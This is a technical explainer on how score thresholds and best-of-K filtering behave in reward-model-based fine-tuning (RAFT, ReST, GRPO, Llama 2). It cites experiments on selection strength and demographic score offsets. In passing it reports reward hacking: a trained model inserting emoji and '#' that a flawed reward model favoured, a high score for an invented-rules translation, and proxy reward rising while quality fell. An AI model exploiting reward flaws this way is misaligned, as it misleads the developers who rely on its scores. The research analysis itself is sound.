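The reward model's training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two answers being compared. Adding a number c(x) to every score for prompt x doesn't change this difference, as *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) explains, so the loss, the accuracy on paired comparisons and the ranking within each prompt all stay the same. A reward model that scored every Moon answer 3 points higher would do equally well on all three measures, but all eight answers would then pass a threshold of 0.5.

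The training data doesn't determine this offset, but the trained network still ends up with some value for it, and that value can reflect things nobody intended. For example, *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) scores identical answers under two versions of a prompt that differ only in demographic details. The reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, gave higher scores under the white and male versions. Answers sampled for the white version scored 0.331 higher under it than under the black version, and answers sampled for the black version also scored 0.153 higher under the white one. Part of the gap between these figures is a small bonus for answers written for the prompt they are scored under. The average of the two, 0.24, is the offset due to the prompt. This offset can't affect which answer best-of-n picks, but with a fixed threshold it would let more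 answers through for one group than for the other.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much of the variation in reward-model scores comes from differences between prompts. On HelpSteer2, a set of prompts with human-rated answers, the share was between 34% and 64% for six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For the human ratings of the same answers, it was about zero, meaning that the average rating was about the same from prompt to prompt.

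A fixed threshold selects very unevenly even when differences between prompts account for half of the variance in scores. If scores are normally distributed and τ is set to keep 30% of all answers, a prompt whose mean score is one standard deviation above the average prompt mean keeps 60% of its answers, and a prompt one standard deviation below keeps 4%. The KL divergence between the filtered and unfiltered answers is 0.5 nats for the first prompt and 3.2 nats for the second.

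A threshold tuned on one set of prompts may also select more or less strongly on another. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set τ to keep 30% of the answers on half of HelpSteer, an earlier dataset. It kept a similar share, 26% to 35%, on the other half. On HelpSteer2, the same τ kept 46% to 60% for five of the six reward models, so the overall strength fell from 1.20 nats to between 0.51 and 0.78.

Training a reward model to predict numerical ratings constrains its offset for each prompt, because the loss penalizes any gap between its average score on that prompt and the average human rating. Comparisons between answers to different prompts would also help, since each one gives information about the difference between two offsets. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't require both answers to share a prompt. Its own argument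 for mixing prompts is that the quality gap between two random answers then tends to be wider, which improves the labels.

### Selecting over the pool is a threshold in disguise

Keeping the K best answers across all prompts implicitly sets τ to the score of the K-th answer, so everything above also applies to pooled selection. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four answers each, the five best answers overall are exactly those that score above 0.65. If the 20 sampled answers stand in for the base distribution, keeping five of them gives a KL divergence of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, whether selection is pooled or best-per-prompt. All of this divergence comes from choosing answers within prompts under best-per-prompt selection, but 0.28 nats of it come from choosing prompts under pooled selection, because one prompt supplies two answers and another supplies none.

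Subtracting each prompt's average score removes the free offset, but it made pooled selection worse for all six reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested. They used 378 HelpSteer prompts, each with four answers that annotators had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They kept the top 30% of all answers by raw score, then repeated the selection after subtracting each prompt's mean score on 12 separately sampled reference answers.

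With raw scores, the kept answers had mean ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible one. Subtracting the means lowered these ratings by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Three of the six reward models were trained only on pairwise comparisons, which do not determine the offset, and one of these three had the largest drop. Evidently their offsets still contained information about which prompts had good answers, even though the training objective did not require it. Subtracting the means also lowered the share of kept answers that followed their instructions on IFEval, a benchmark with automatic checks, by 6 to 11 percentage points.

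A fixed score threshold selects harder on some HelpSteer prompts than on others because the prompts differ in how good their answers are, with about a quarter of the variation in human ratings lying between prompts. Changing only the number of answers taken from each prompt, while keeping each reward model's ranking within prompts, could have improved the selection by a calculated 0.36 to 0.48 points. Perfecting the rankings as well would have added only about another 0.05. For a pool like this, knowing which prompts to draw from matters far more than knowing which answer to a given prompt is best, but the usual reward model benchmarks test only how well a model ranks answers to the same prompt.

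A training experiment in *Poolwise* separates ranking answers within a prompt from comparing them across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on the ratings of four answers to each prompt, with either the correct average rating for each prompt, averages shuffled between prompts, or no information about the average. At 1.7 billion parameters, the version without averages ranked answers within a prompt best, ordering 76.1% of pairs correctly against 75.3% for the version with correct averages. But in pooled selection it chose answers rated 0.12 points lower.

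Ranking answers within each prompt prevents arbitrary score offsets between prompts from affecting the filter, but it also means keeping the top-ranked answers to prompts where every answer is poor. How much this matters for the final model is unclear. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned models on data filtered with and without this ranking and detected no difference.

Lambert suggests comparing each filter with a random control that keeps the same number of answers. For best-per-prompt selection, this isolates the effect of choosing better answers, because both runs use every prompt equally. For pooled selection, a random draw from the pool doesn't reproduce the filter's mix of prompts, so any difference could come from better answers or easier prompts. A control that randomly chose as many answers for each prompt as the filter kept would separate these effects.

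### Pass/fail checks leave no cutoff to turn

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check each answer and score it 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Any threshold τ between 0 and 1 then keeps the same answers, as Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues note in *Beyond Human Data* (2023). The selection strength on each prompt is ln(1/pass rate). A prompt the model solves 90% of the time gets 0.11 nats of selection, one it solves half the time gets 0.69, and one it solves 1% of the time gets 4.61. To change the strength, a developer has to change the prompts, the checker, the sampling settings or the model.

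Drawing more samples per prompt makes best-of-n stricter when the score is graded, but with a pass/fail score it only adds more correct answers from the same target distribution. Singh and colleagues tested extra sampling with their method, ReST-EM, which samples solutions, keeps the correct ones, fine-tunes the original model on them and repeats. On MATH, a set of competition problems, one round with three times as many solutions per problem gave Google's PaLM 2-L model an accuracy of 40.3%, compared with 41.0% after two rounds of the standard procedure and 41.9% after three.

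In each round they drew 32 solutions for each of the 7,500 MATH training problems and 64 for each of 2,342 programming problems from APPS. They kept at most 10 solutions per problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate the data. With 32 samples, the cap affects problems that the model solves more than about 31% of the time, so these problems all contribute nearly the same number of solutions. Harder problems still contribute fewer. A problem with a 3% pass rate yields about one correct solution, and many problems yield none. Only about 5,000 of the MATH problems had at least one correct solution to train on.

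Singh and colleagues sorted problems by how often the original model solved them. Accuracy rose in every group, and it rose most on problems the original model had solved 25% to 75% of the time. That range contains the 37% pass rate at which a prompt contributes most to answer selection, although the match may be partly a coincidence, since very easy problems have little room to improve anyway.

Stronger selection on hard prompts also gives the checker's errors more influence. Suppose that 0.5% of all samples reach the right final answer through faulty reasoning. If the model solves a problem properly half the time, these samples make up about 1% of what the filter keeps. If it solves the problem properly only 0.5% of the time, they make up half. ReST-EM's developers tried giving the model the correct answer to help it with difficult problems, but dropped the idea after the number of solutions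 with a correct answer and incorrect reasoning rose substantially.

### Prompts with no correct answer

When every sample fails, a correct-only filter drops the prompt. This discards training data, but reinforcement learning experiments suggest that training on such prompts can be worse. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compares RAFT with several methods that also learn from wrong answers. The simplest, Reinforce, raises the probability of correct answers and lowers that of wrong ones. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) measures each answer against the average score for its prompt. If the answers to a prompt are all correct or all wrong, every score equals the average and the prompt has no effect on training.

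Two models were trained on a pool of about 860,000 mathematics problems. Each iteration drew 1,024 problems and sampled four answers to each. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks. RAFT++ is RAFT with a correction for samples drawn from a slightly older version of the model.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
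| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4% | 28.5% |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models, even though it trained only on correct answers. To find out why GRPO differed from plain Reinforce, Xiong and colleagues added GRPO's features to Reinforce one at a time on the LLaMA model. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation made little difference. Removing prompts whose answers were all wrong produced the largest gain, while removing prompts whose answers were all right did little by itself. Reinforce-Rej removes both kinds of prompts.

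In this experiment, all-wrong prompts did damage because training made wrong answers less likely with no right answer to reinforce. A correct-only filter avoids this damage because it drops every answer to such a prompt, but the model then learns nothing from the prompt. With four samples, a problem that the model solves on 1% of attempts yields a correct answer only 4% of the times it comes up. Xiong and colleagues also found that RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first. It slowed after about 100 iterations, when its answers had become much less varied, and GRPO then overtook it.

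### A controlled comparison on 100 prompts

GRPO had a much larger lead in Chaudhry's experiment with counting problems. The experiment tested whether the advantage of reinforcement learning comes only from the prompts it learns from. The task was to apply a series of filters and transformations to a range of integers and report a single number. Chaudhry trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and with filtered fine-tuning on three sets of prompts: 100 easy problems, 100 problems of mixed difficulty, and a "curated" set of the 73 mixed problems that the base model had solved between one and seven times in eight attempts. GRPO would usually be able to learn from these 73.

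Chaudhry ran each combination with three random seeds and registered the main hypotheses before training. Filtered fine-tuning also had 27 tuning runs, while GRPO used a published recipe unchanged. The table shows accuracy on 300 held-out problems, where the base model scored 67.3%.

| Training prompts | Filtered fine-tuning | GRPO | GRPO's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 |
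| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 |

In the mixed set, the pass/fail filter kept only 9% of the samples for hard problems after removing exact duplicates, compared with about 58% for easy and medium problems. Five prompts had no correct samples. GRPO's gains came mostly from hard problems. On the hard third of the test set, the base model scored 29%, filtered fine-tuning scored between 23% and 30%, and GRPO scored between 41% and 58%.

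The experiment doesn't establish whether the filter lost because it kept too few answers to hard problems. Curating the prompts didn't help filtered fine-tuning, but curation removes only the easiest and hardest prompts. Each remaining prompt still contributes answers in proportion to its pass rate, so easy problems continue to dominate. Chaudhry notes that capping the answers per prompt or sampling equally across difficulty levels might narrow the gap, but did not have the computing budget to try either.

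Stale samples explain part of the gap. When Chaudhry ran three rounds of filtered fine-tuning on the curated prompts, sampling from the updated model each time, accuracy rose by 3.2 points, about 30% of GRPO's lead. This estimate is rough, because re-evaluating the same model on a different machine could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points. The RAFT runs of Xiong and colleagues may have stayed so close to GRPO because they drew new samples at every iteration and used thousands of times as many problems.

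### A cutoff can select for a kind of task

The acceptance rate varies with more than difficulty. If long tasks tend to score lower than short ones, a fixed threshold shifts the data toward short tasks, and the model may learn to treat every task as a short one.

Islam, Thakur and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in *CacheRL* when they trained a small model to use tools such as web search and calculators. They had GPT-5 score the final answers in 1,527 example transcripts from 0 to 5 and kept the 673 that scored at least 3. These averaged 1.5 tool calls, compared with 8.1 in the team's original fine-tuning data. After training on the kept transcripts alone, the model called a tool on 52% of tasks, down from 83%.

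The score cutoff wasn't the only cause, because the team had already limited the 1,527 transcripts to five tool calls or fewer. They would have been shorter than the original data under any threshold. Islam and colleagues don't report the average before the score filter, so we can't tell how much the cutoff added. These were also prepared transcripts, not samples from the model in training. Still, an acceptance rate that looks moderate, 44% here, can go with a large change in behaviour that the score doesn't measure. The team restored the tool use by mixing the 673 accepted transcripts with 3,689 original ones, which also raised the model's validation reward from 0.43 to 0.61.

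### Caps, deduplication and per-prompt cutoffs

A fixed threshold changes the mix of prompts and also selects harder on some prompts than on others. Most remedies address only one of these two side effects. The table applies several remedies to the example with acceptance rates of 0.5 and 0.01, and the columns in nats give the two parts of the KL split.

| Rule | Hard prompt's share of data | Choosing prompts | Choosing answers |
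|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold alone | 2% | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Threshold, at most 10 kept of 32 | 3% | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Threshold, at most 1 kept of 32 | 22% | 0.17 | 1.54 |
| Threshold, sampling until 1 passes | 50% | 0 | 2.65 |
| Top 25.5% of each prompt | 50% | 0 | 1.37 |

A cap discards surplus answers from easy prompts. If the answers to keep are chosen at random, their distribution for each prompt doesn't change, so the strength on that prompt remains ln(1/q(x)). But the cap makes the mix of prompts more even, which raises the average strength across the data because the prompts with the strongest selection now carry more weight. A cap as loose as ReST-EM's 10 of 32 barely helps a prompt with a 1% acceptance rate.

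Sampling until each prompt has an accepted answer completely balances the mix of prompts, but the hard prompt then takes 100 draws on average, compared with two for the easy one. The hard prompt's training answers are also subject to the full 4.61 nats of selection, along with any reward model errors that come with it.

Deduplication works somewhat like a per-prompt cap, since easy prompts with short answers tend to produce the most repeats. Chaudhry removed exact duplicates, but the remaining data still came overwhelmingly from easier problems. Lambert describes a stricter version that keeps one answer per prompt. Removing duplicates also changes the distribution within a prompt. If one answer accounts for half of a prompt's accepted samples, deduplication reduces it to a single copy, so the kept pool is no longer the top share of the base distribution.

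Only a cutoff set separately for each prompt gives every prompt the same selection strength. Top-fraction and top-k filters do this directly, and a threshold on percentiles instead of raw scores is equivalent. However, these filters don't enforce an absolute standard. In the example, keeping the top 25.5% of answers to the hard prompt means that about 96% of the kept answers score below τ. That may be acceptable if τ marks the difference between a fair and a good explanation. If the score comes from a program that checks mathematics, the answers below τ are wrong, and since they all score 0, ranking them doesn't show which are better.

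Some methods use a threshold to choose prompts and something else to choose answers. *ReST-RL* (Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang, 2025) samples several solutions to each programming problem and drops the problem if the standard deviation of their rewards falls below a set value, since there is then little to learn from comparing them. If the best solution reaches a minimum reward, the method also has the model continue from that solution's opening lines. This should raise the acceptance rate on hard problems without changing the cutoff, because the model starts partway through a successful solution. *ReST-RL* then trains with GRPO on the new continuations, so its results don't show how well this would work when the model simply imitates the answers that pass.

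## What cutoffs did RAFT and ReST use, and what happened when they were varied?

RAFT and ReST, both introduced in 2023, use different cutoffs. RAFT ranks the answers to each prompt and keeps the best one, while ReST keeps every answer that scores above a fixed threshold. This difference disappears when the reward only marks answers as right or wrong. The later version of RAFT that Xiong and colleagues describe keeps every answer with the top reward, which usually means every correct one, and ReST's successor, ReST-EM by Singh and colleagues, also keeps the correct ones. The original RAFT and ReST used graded rewards, so their cutoffs could be tightened or loosened.

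### RAFT began with a pooled cutoff

In the first version of RAFT, Dong and colleagues sampled one answer per prompt in a batch and kept the highest-scoring fraction of the whole batch. For text, they used batches of 1,280 and kept a fifth, which gives a total KL of ln 5, or 1.61 nats, per round. For images, they kept a twentieth, which gives ln 20, or 3.00 nats.

A cutoff limits how far one round's target can lie from the current model, but it doesn't limit the number of rounds, so a model can still degrade badly under a fairly mild cutoff such as keeping a fifth of the samples. In one task, LLaMA-7B continued film reviews and a sentiment classifier rewarded positive text. Models whose mean reward passed 2 tended to respond "it is a great film and I highly recommend it" to most prompts, whatever the context. Dong and colleagues therefore limited the rise in perplexity, which measures how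 badly the model predicts real reviews, to 5%. Within that limit, the reward rose only from 0.10 to 0.43.

The published version of RAFT ranks answers within each prompt instead of pooling them across prompts. Its reward model was trained only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so Dong and colleagues concluded that comparing scores across prompts is meaningless. That is probably too strong, since Modrzejewski and Radzikowski later found useful information in such comparisons. Dong and colleagues note that pooled ranking needs fewer samples, so it remains an option where scores are comparable.

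### Quadrupling K raised the final reward only slightly

The main experiments used HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices between pairs of assistant replies. The 3-billion-parameter reward model matched the human choice on 75.8% of validation pairs. Dong and colleagues first fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the preferred replies, which gave a mean test reward of 0.772. In each RAFT round, they took 2,048 prompts, sampled K answers to each, and trained for two passes on the highest-reward answer to each prompt. A larger K requires more sampling but leaves the training set the same size. At K = 32, the model generates 65,536 answers to produce 2,048 training examples.

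The table gives the final test reward for three values of K, with the sampling temperature fixed at 0.85. The last two columns come from the one-round formulas for best-of-n, and the mean gain is in standard deviations, assuming normally distributed scores.

| K | Final reward | Gain over 0.772 | One-round KL (nats) | One-round mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.180 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.42 |
| 16 | 2.251 | 1.48 | 1.84 | 1.77 |
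| 32 | 2.329 | 1.56 | 2.50 | 2.07 |

Raising K from 8 to 32 doubles the KL of one round and raises its expected gain by 45%, but the final reward gain was only 11% larger, probably because RAFT runs for many rounds. A weaker filter moves the model less in each round but can keep moving it in later rounds, so much of the difference disappears by the end of training.

The Bradley–Terry formula converts a difference in reward into a predicted probability that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer. The 1.41-point gap between the K = 8 model and its starting point corresponds to a probability of 80%, and the 0.149-point gap between K = 8 and K = 32 corresponds to 54%. These figures may be too high, because Dong and colleagues found their reward model overconfident when it predicted a strong preference.

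A difference that small is hard to confirm with human judges. Dong and colleagues had human experts and GPT-4 compare pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote them, and they used 100 prompts to compare K = 32 with K = 8. Sampling error on 100 prompts is about five percentage points, so a true 54–46 split could easily come out as a tie or a loss.

### Temperature changes what the filter has to choose from

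Sampling temperature is a separate setting from K. Best-of-8 has the same KL relative to the answers it ranks at any temperature, but a higher temperature makes those answers more varied and, usually, worse on average, so the winner's score can rise or fall. For normally distributed scores, the expected winner scores 1.42 standard deviations above the mean with eight answers and 2.07 with 32. If a higher temperature lowers the mean by 0.3 points, the standard deviation has to grow by more than 0.21 points for the best-of-8 winner to score higher, but only by more than 0.14 for best-of-32. A run with a larger K can therefore use a higher temperature.

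Filtering also works poorly when the sampled answers vary too little. Dong and colleagues warn that RAFT can get stuck at the start if the model almost never produces an answer that the reward model scores highly, because the filter then has nothing good to keep. They suggest starting with ordinary fine-tuning on expert examples. For the detoxification task, they chose prompts with high toxicity scores so that the reward would distinguish more clearly between answers.

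Sampling at a temperature below 1 also changes the model, even without a filter. The next-token loss trains the model to reproduce the sampled answers at temperature 1. If the model gives two possible next words probabilities of 80% and 20%, sampling at 0.85 produces them 84% and 16% of the time, and training on those samples moves the model toward 84%. So part of the change in a RAFT run at 0.85 comes from making likely words more likely, regardless of their reward. A control run at the same temperature with K = 1 would measure this effect.

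### A KL penalty redirects the filter without weakening it

Dong and colleagues also tried putting RLHF's KL penalty into the score that RAFT uses for ranking:

adjusted score = r(x, y) − β · ln(π_now(y|x) / π_start(y|x))

Here π_now is the current model, π_start is the model before the first round, and β sets the size of the penalty. An answer loses points if training has made it more likely than it was at the start.

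In the first round the two models are the same, so the penalty is zero for every answer. In later rounds the penalty can change which answer wins. In the Moon example, F scores 1.6 and B scores 1.0. With β at 0.1, B wins if earlier rounds have raised F's log probability by over 6 nats more than B's, which means that F's probability has grown by a factor more than about 400 times as large as B's.

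A larger β weakens the whole optimization in RLHF but not in RAFT, where best-of-8 still keeps one answer in eight. If ties are rare, the KL between the kept pool and the current model is 1.20 nats for any β, since the best-of-n formula holds for whatever score the filter ranks by. Anil and colleagues showed that filtering already implicitly limits KL from the model that produced the samples. The penalty adds a pull toward the original model, so successive rounds should move the policy less far from it. A developer who wants weaker optimization in each round has to lower K.

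### The reward can rise while the answers get worse

The K test mainly measures the score from the reward model that RAFT trains against. A higher score at K = 32 therefore shows that stronger selection is better at raising that score, but it doesn't show that the answers improved.

Dong and colleagues also ran RAFT with K = 32 after adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score. The noise-free reward rose almost as steadily as without the noise. This may be because the noise weakened selection only to about the level of K = 8, which reached nearly the same final reward as K = 32. If the real scores for a prompt also had a standard deviation of about 1, the noise would cut the expected gain of best-of-32 from 2.07 to 1.46 standard deviations, about the same as best-of-8 without noise. RAFT also worked well when they shifted all the scores for a prompt together, which leaves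 the ranking within the prompt unchanged.

But fresh noise is an easy case, because it raises the scores of different answers each time, so the model can't learn to exploit it. In an earlier version of the dialogue experiment, the reward model mistakenly gave higher scores to answers with emoji and the "#" sign. The model being trained soon began inserting them at random positions. Dong and colleagues noticed because measures of word variety in the filtered data fell quickly, and they fixed the problem by cleaning or deleting the affected answers. This was easy because RAFT separates sampling from training, so a developer can inspect the exact examples before training on them.

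The RAFT paper also reports training with K = 16 against two smaller reward models while tracking the score from the 3-billion-parameter one. The score from the larger model rose and then fell, usually starting to fall around when the score from the smaller model levelled off or slowed. The fall was steeper in training against the weakest reward model, which had 124 million parameters. The experiment shows that overoptimization occurs under this filter, but K was 16 throughout, so it doesn't show whether a larger K brings it on sooner.

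### An outside test of RAFT with a separate measure of quality

In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied RAFT to translation with K = 8 and a temperature of 0.85. Their reward came from COMET-QE-DA, a model that scores translations without using a human translation for comparison. They measured quality mainly with BLEURT, which compares the output with a human translation and agrees well with human judgements. They trained LLaMA-2-7B and the translation model NLLB-200-1.3B on language pairs with plenty of training data and pairs with little.

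In three of the four runs, BLEURT fell during at least part of training while the reward rose. The table shows the change in BLEURT from the model before RAFT to the checkpoint that did best on development data.

| Model and language pairs | RAFT | RAFT+ |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, plenty of data | +2.1 | +2.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, little data | +11.0 | +10.9 |
| NLLB-200-1.3B, plenty of data | +0.5 | +1.9 |
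| NLLB-200-1.3B, little data | −18.0 | +6.6 |

RAFT+ is the same method with an added check that rejects any translation in the wrong language or far too long or short for its source. The reward model often missed these errors. It gave 2.84 to a correct English translation of a Chinese phrase about how to drink Red Label whisky, 4.58 to a German one, and 5.60 to an English one that added a list of invented rules for responsible drinking, so best-of-8 would keep the last one.

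A K of 8 therefore produced both one of the largest improvements and one of the worst failures. Adding the check turned the failure into a gain without changing K, so in this case the errors among the top-scoring answers mattered far more than how strictly the filter selected. The failure would also have been easy to miss, because COMET, another automatic metric closely related to the reward model, rose by 2.4 points in the run where BLEURT fell by 18.

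He and colleagues then varied K and the temperature for RAFT+, using LLaMA-2-7B on the language pairs with plenty of data. Translation quality improved with more candidates, but by less and less, and it got worse as the temperature kept rising. This is better evidence about K than the original test because it doesn't rely on the training reward alone. However, it covers only one model and one task, and a rule had already removed the most obvious errors.

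### ReST's thresholds

Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) also worked on translation in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*. Their method alternates between a "Grow" step, in which the model writes many translations of each source sentence, and an "Improve" step, in which it trains on those whose reward exceeds a threshold τ. Because sampling takes a lot of compute, ReST runs several Improve steps on the same translations, raising τ each time.

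Gulcehre and colleagues used Metric X, which scores translations without a human reference, as the reward and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. They took their thresholds from 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, skipping the lowest ones when they used fewer steps. They sampled at temperature 0.8.

| Dataset | Translations per source | Total translations | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT 2014, German to English | 100 | 16 million | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 |
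| WMT 2020, Chinese to English | 25 | 890 million | 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 |
| Web Domain, English to Chinese | 1,000 | 3 million | 0.95, 0.99 |

Because the threshold is fixed, sampling more translations per source sentence only raises the chance that at least one translation of a difficult sentence passes. If 1% of a sentence's translations score above τ, that chance is 22% with 25 samples, 63% with 100, and almost 100% with 1,000. The optimization strength on that sentence is the same in all three cases.

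Gulcehre and colleagues report the thresholds but not the share of translations that pass them, so we can't convert 0.95 or 0.99 into nats. The first IWSLT threshold, 0.7, was mild because it was close to the supervised model's mean reward of about 0.71 on the validation set.

ReST also puts the original human translations through the same filter and trains on those that pass, so the base distribution is a mixture of the model's outputs and human translations. Before filtering, the human share is only about 1% on IWSLT, where there are 100 samples for each human translation, and about 4% on WMT. The filtered data can still contain translations that the model would almost never have written, so the limit of 1/A on the density ratio applies to the mixture and not to the model alone.

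### Does a threshold above the mean guarantee improvement?

Gulcehre and colleagues argue for setting τ to at least V, the current model's mean reward. Every translation that passes the filter then scores above V, so training on these translations should raise the model's mean reward.

The argument holds only if the model accurately reproduces the filtered data for each source sentence and every source sentence has some translations that pass. Suppose there are two equally common sentences. All translations of the easy one score 0.9 and all translations of the hard one score 0.4, so V is 0.65. A threshold of 0.7 keeps everything for the easy sentence and nothing for the hard one. The kept data averages 0.9, but only because the filter dropped the hard sentence. The model has learned nothing new about either sentence, so its mean reward is still 0.65.

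When the two requirements hold, the threshold doesn't need to be above the mean, because removing any low scorers raises the average. In the Moon example, the eight answers average 0. A threshold of −1 removes only C and G, and the remaining six average 0.47. A threshold above V guarantees a minimum improvement, since the filtered average must exceed τ. Under the argument's assumptions, raising τ always helps until no translations are left, so the argument can't be used to decide how strict the filter should be. The practical limits come from small training sets and errors in the reward model, which the argument leaves out.

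### The reward rose with each threshold

Mean reward rose with every Improve step on all three datasets. The table shows the IWSLT results on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| Supervised model | 70.9 |
| One Grow step, no filter | 71.9 |
| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| Two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 83.1 |

In the unfiltered control run, training on the full set of translations added 1 point. Four filtered steps added another 5.9, so filtering accounted for most of the gain. The results don't show how much any particular threshold contributed, because each Improve step continued from the previous model for up to 500,000 more updates, and the models trained with the strictest cutoffs had therefore also trained the longest. Gulcehre and colleagues also picked the checkpoint with the highest reward at each step, which favours outputs the reward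 model scores highly. To isolate the cutoff's effect, they would have had to train separate models at 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 for the same number of updates.

The ReST paper also compared its models with the supervised model using best-of-n selection at inference. The best ReST model with fewer than 10 samples reached the same reward as the supervised model with 200. Measured by reward, fine-tuning therefore replaced a more than twentyfold increase in sampling.

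### Percentile cutoffs flattened after the 90th percentile

Gulcehre and colleagues recognized that a single threshold could leave difficult sentences with no training data. In an appendix, they tried a separate cutoff for each IWSLT sentence, set at a given percentile of the scores of its translations. This is a top-fraction filter, with a strength of 2.30 nats at the 90th percentile and 4.61 nats at the 99th.

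The reward rose as the percentile increased, but the gains became small after the 90th. If scores were normally distributed, however, going from the top 10% to the top 1% should raise the mean score of the kept translations by another 0.91 standard deviations. The rescaled reward can't exceed 1, so there may have been little room for improvement above the 90th percentile. Having less data may also have limited the gains. With 100 translations per sentence, the 90th percentile leaves about 1.6 million training examples and the 99th leaves about 160,000, and Gulcehre and colleagues note that language models quickly overfit small datasets. Their experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

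The percentile cutoff gave broadly similar results to a fixed threshold, which is a little surprising because the two rules distribute optimization strength so differently across sentences. Metric X scores may be roughly comparable across sentences, unlike the scores of a reward model trained only on comparisons within a prompt. Averages over a whole validation set may also hide losses on the hardest sentences, where a percentile cutoff should help.

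### Cutoffs between the mean and the maximum

The appendix also tests a cutoff that lies between the mean and the maximum score for each sentence:

τ = γ · max + (1 − γ) · mean

The filter keeps every output that scores above the sentence's average when γ = 0, and only the top-scoring output as γ approaches 1. The Moon answers have a mean score of 0 and a maximum of 1.6, so γ = 0.5 sets the cutoff at 0.8 and keeps B and F.

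This rule is stricter when there are more samples, because the maximum of a larger sample tends to be higher. For normally distributed scores, γ = 0.5 keeps about the top 10% of 100 translations but about the top 16% of 25. The cutoff also depends heavily on the single highest score. If the reward model gave F a score of 3.2 instead of 1.6, the cutoff would rise to 1.7 and B would no longer pass, even though its own score was unchanged. A top-quarter filter would keep both F and B in either case. Extreme scores are more likely than others to be mistakes, so one overrated answer can raise the cutoff enough to exclude good ones.

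It performed about as well as the percentile rule. With a single Improve step, raising γ increased the reward substantially. Over several steps, the result depended heavily on the starting value of γ and the number of steps.

### Human raters ranked the ReST models differently

Gulcehre and colleagues also had people score translations from 0 to 6. Raters saw each source sentence with one translation from the supervised model and one from a ReST model. Every ReST variant scored significantly higher than the supervised model, so optimizing the reward did improve the translations.

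But the variants that people liked best did not have the highest reward. Reward kept rising with a second Grow step, while human scores were best after one. Raters also liked a variant trained with a different loss, B-VMPO, which includes a KL term to prevent overfitting to the reward. Gulcehre and colleagues think the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the model it started from.

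The reward model sometimes gave a translation a higher score simply for repeating a sentence. Its scores were also least consistent on poor translations, varying widely among those that people rated 3 or lower, probably because it had learned mostly from good ones. Some poor translations will therefore pass even a strict threshold, and the next round of training will teach the translation model to write more like them. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest retraining the reward model between Grow steps on human ratings of the newest samples.

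BLEU, an older metric that counts word sequences shared with a human translation, didn't change under ReST, even though reward rose a lot. Under PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, BLEU fell by nearly 8 points.

The human evaluation is better evidence about repeated sampling than about where to put the cutoff, because the variants differed in their loss and in their numbers of Grow and Improve steps, and a higher threshold always came with more training. People might have preferred a model trained up to a threshold of 0.9 to one trained up to 0.99, but testing that would require two models that differ only in the threshold.

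## How do Llama-style pipelines choose what to keep?

Meta used the same best-of-K rule as RAFT to train the chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, two families of freely downloadable models. For Llama 3, it added more filters after this step. Meta's reports are useful partly because they describe choices that made the models worse.

### Llama 2 kept the best of K, but K is unknown

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, describe five successive chat models, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. At each stage they sampled K answers to every prompt from the latest 70-billion-parameter model, scored them with the best reward model available at the time, and fine-tuned on the highest-scoring one. Until V4 they used only this method. After that they also ran PPO on the fine-tuned model before sampling again. They trained the smaller Llama 2 chat models on the answers kept from the 70B model.

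The Llama 2 paper doesn't give K, but it plots the possible benefit of a larger K. The plot shows the highest and median rewards among N answers, averaged over the training prompts, for N from 1 to 100. The median stays flat while the maximum keeps rising, and Touvron and colleagues interpret the gap as the potential gain from fine-tuning on the best answer. If scores were normally distributed, the gap would be 1.54 standard deviations at 10 samples, 2.04 at 30 and 2.51 at 100. The corresponding KL divergences are 1.40, 2.43 and 3.62 nats, so not knowing K leaves the filter's strength uncertain by a factor of more than two.

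The plotted gain is measured in proxy reward, and some of it is probably noise. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of pairs where they rated one answer significantly better, but on only 54.7% of pairs where they rated the difference negligible or were unsure. If scores are normally distributed, the top two of 30 answers differ by 0.43 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.13 for a random pair. So the final choice is often between similar answers, where the reward model is least reliable. Human annotators also agree with each other less on such pairs, so better training would fix only part of the problem.

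### The temperature with the highest reward may not be the best one

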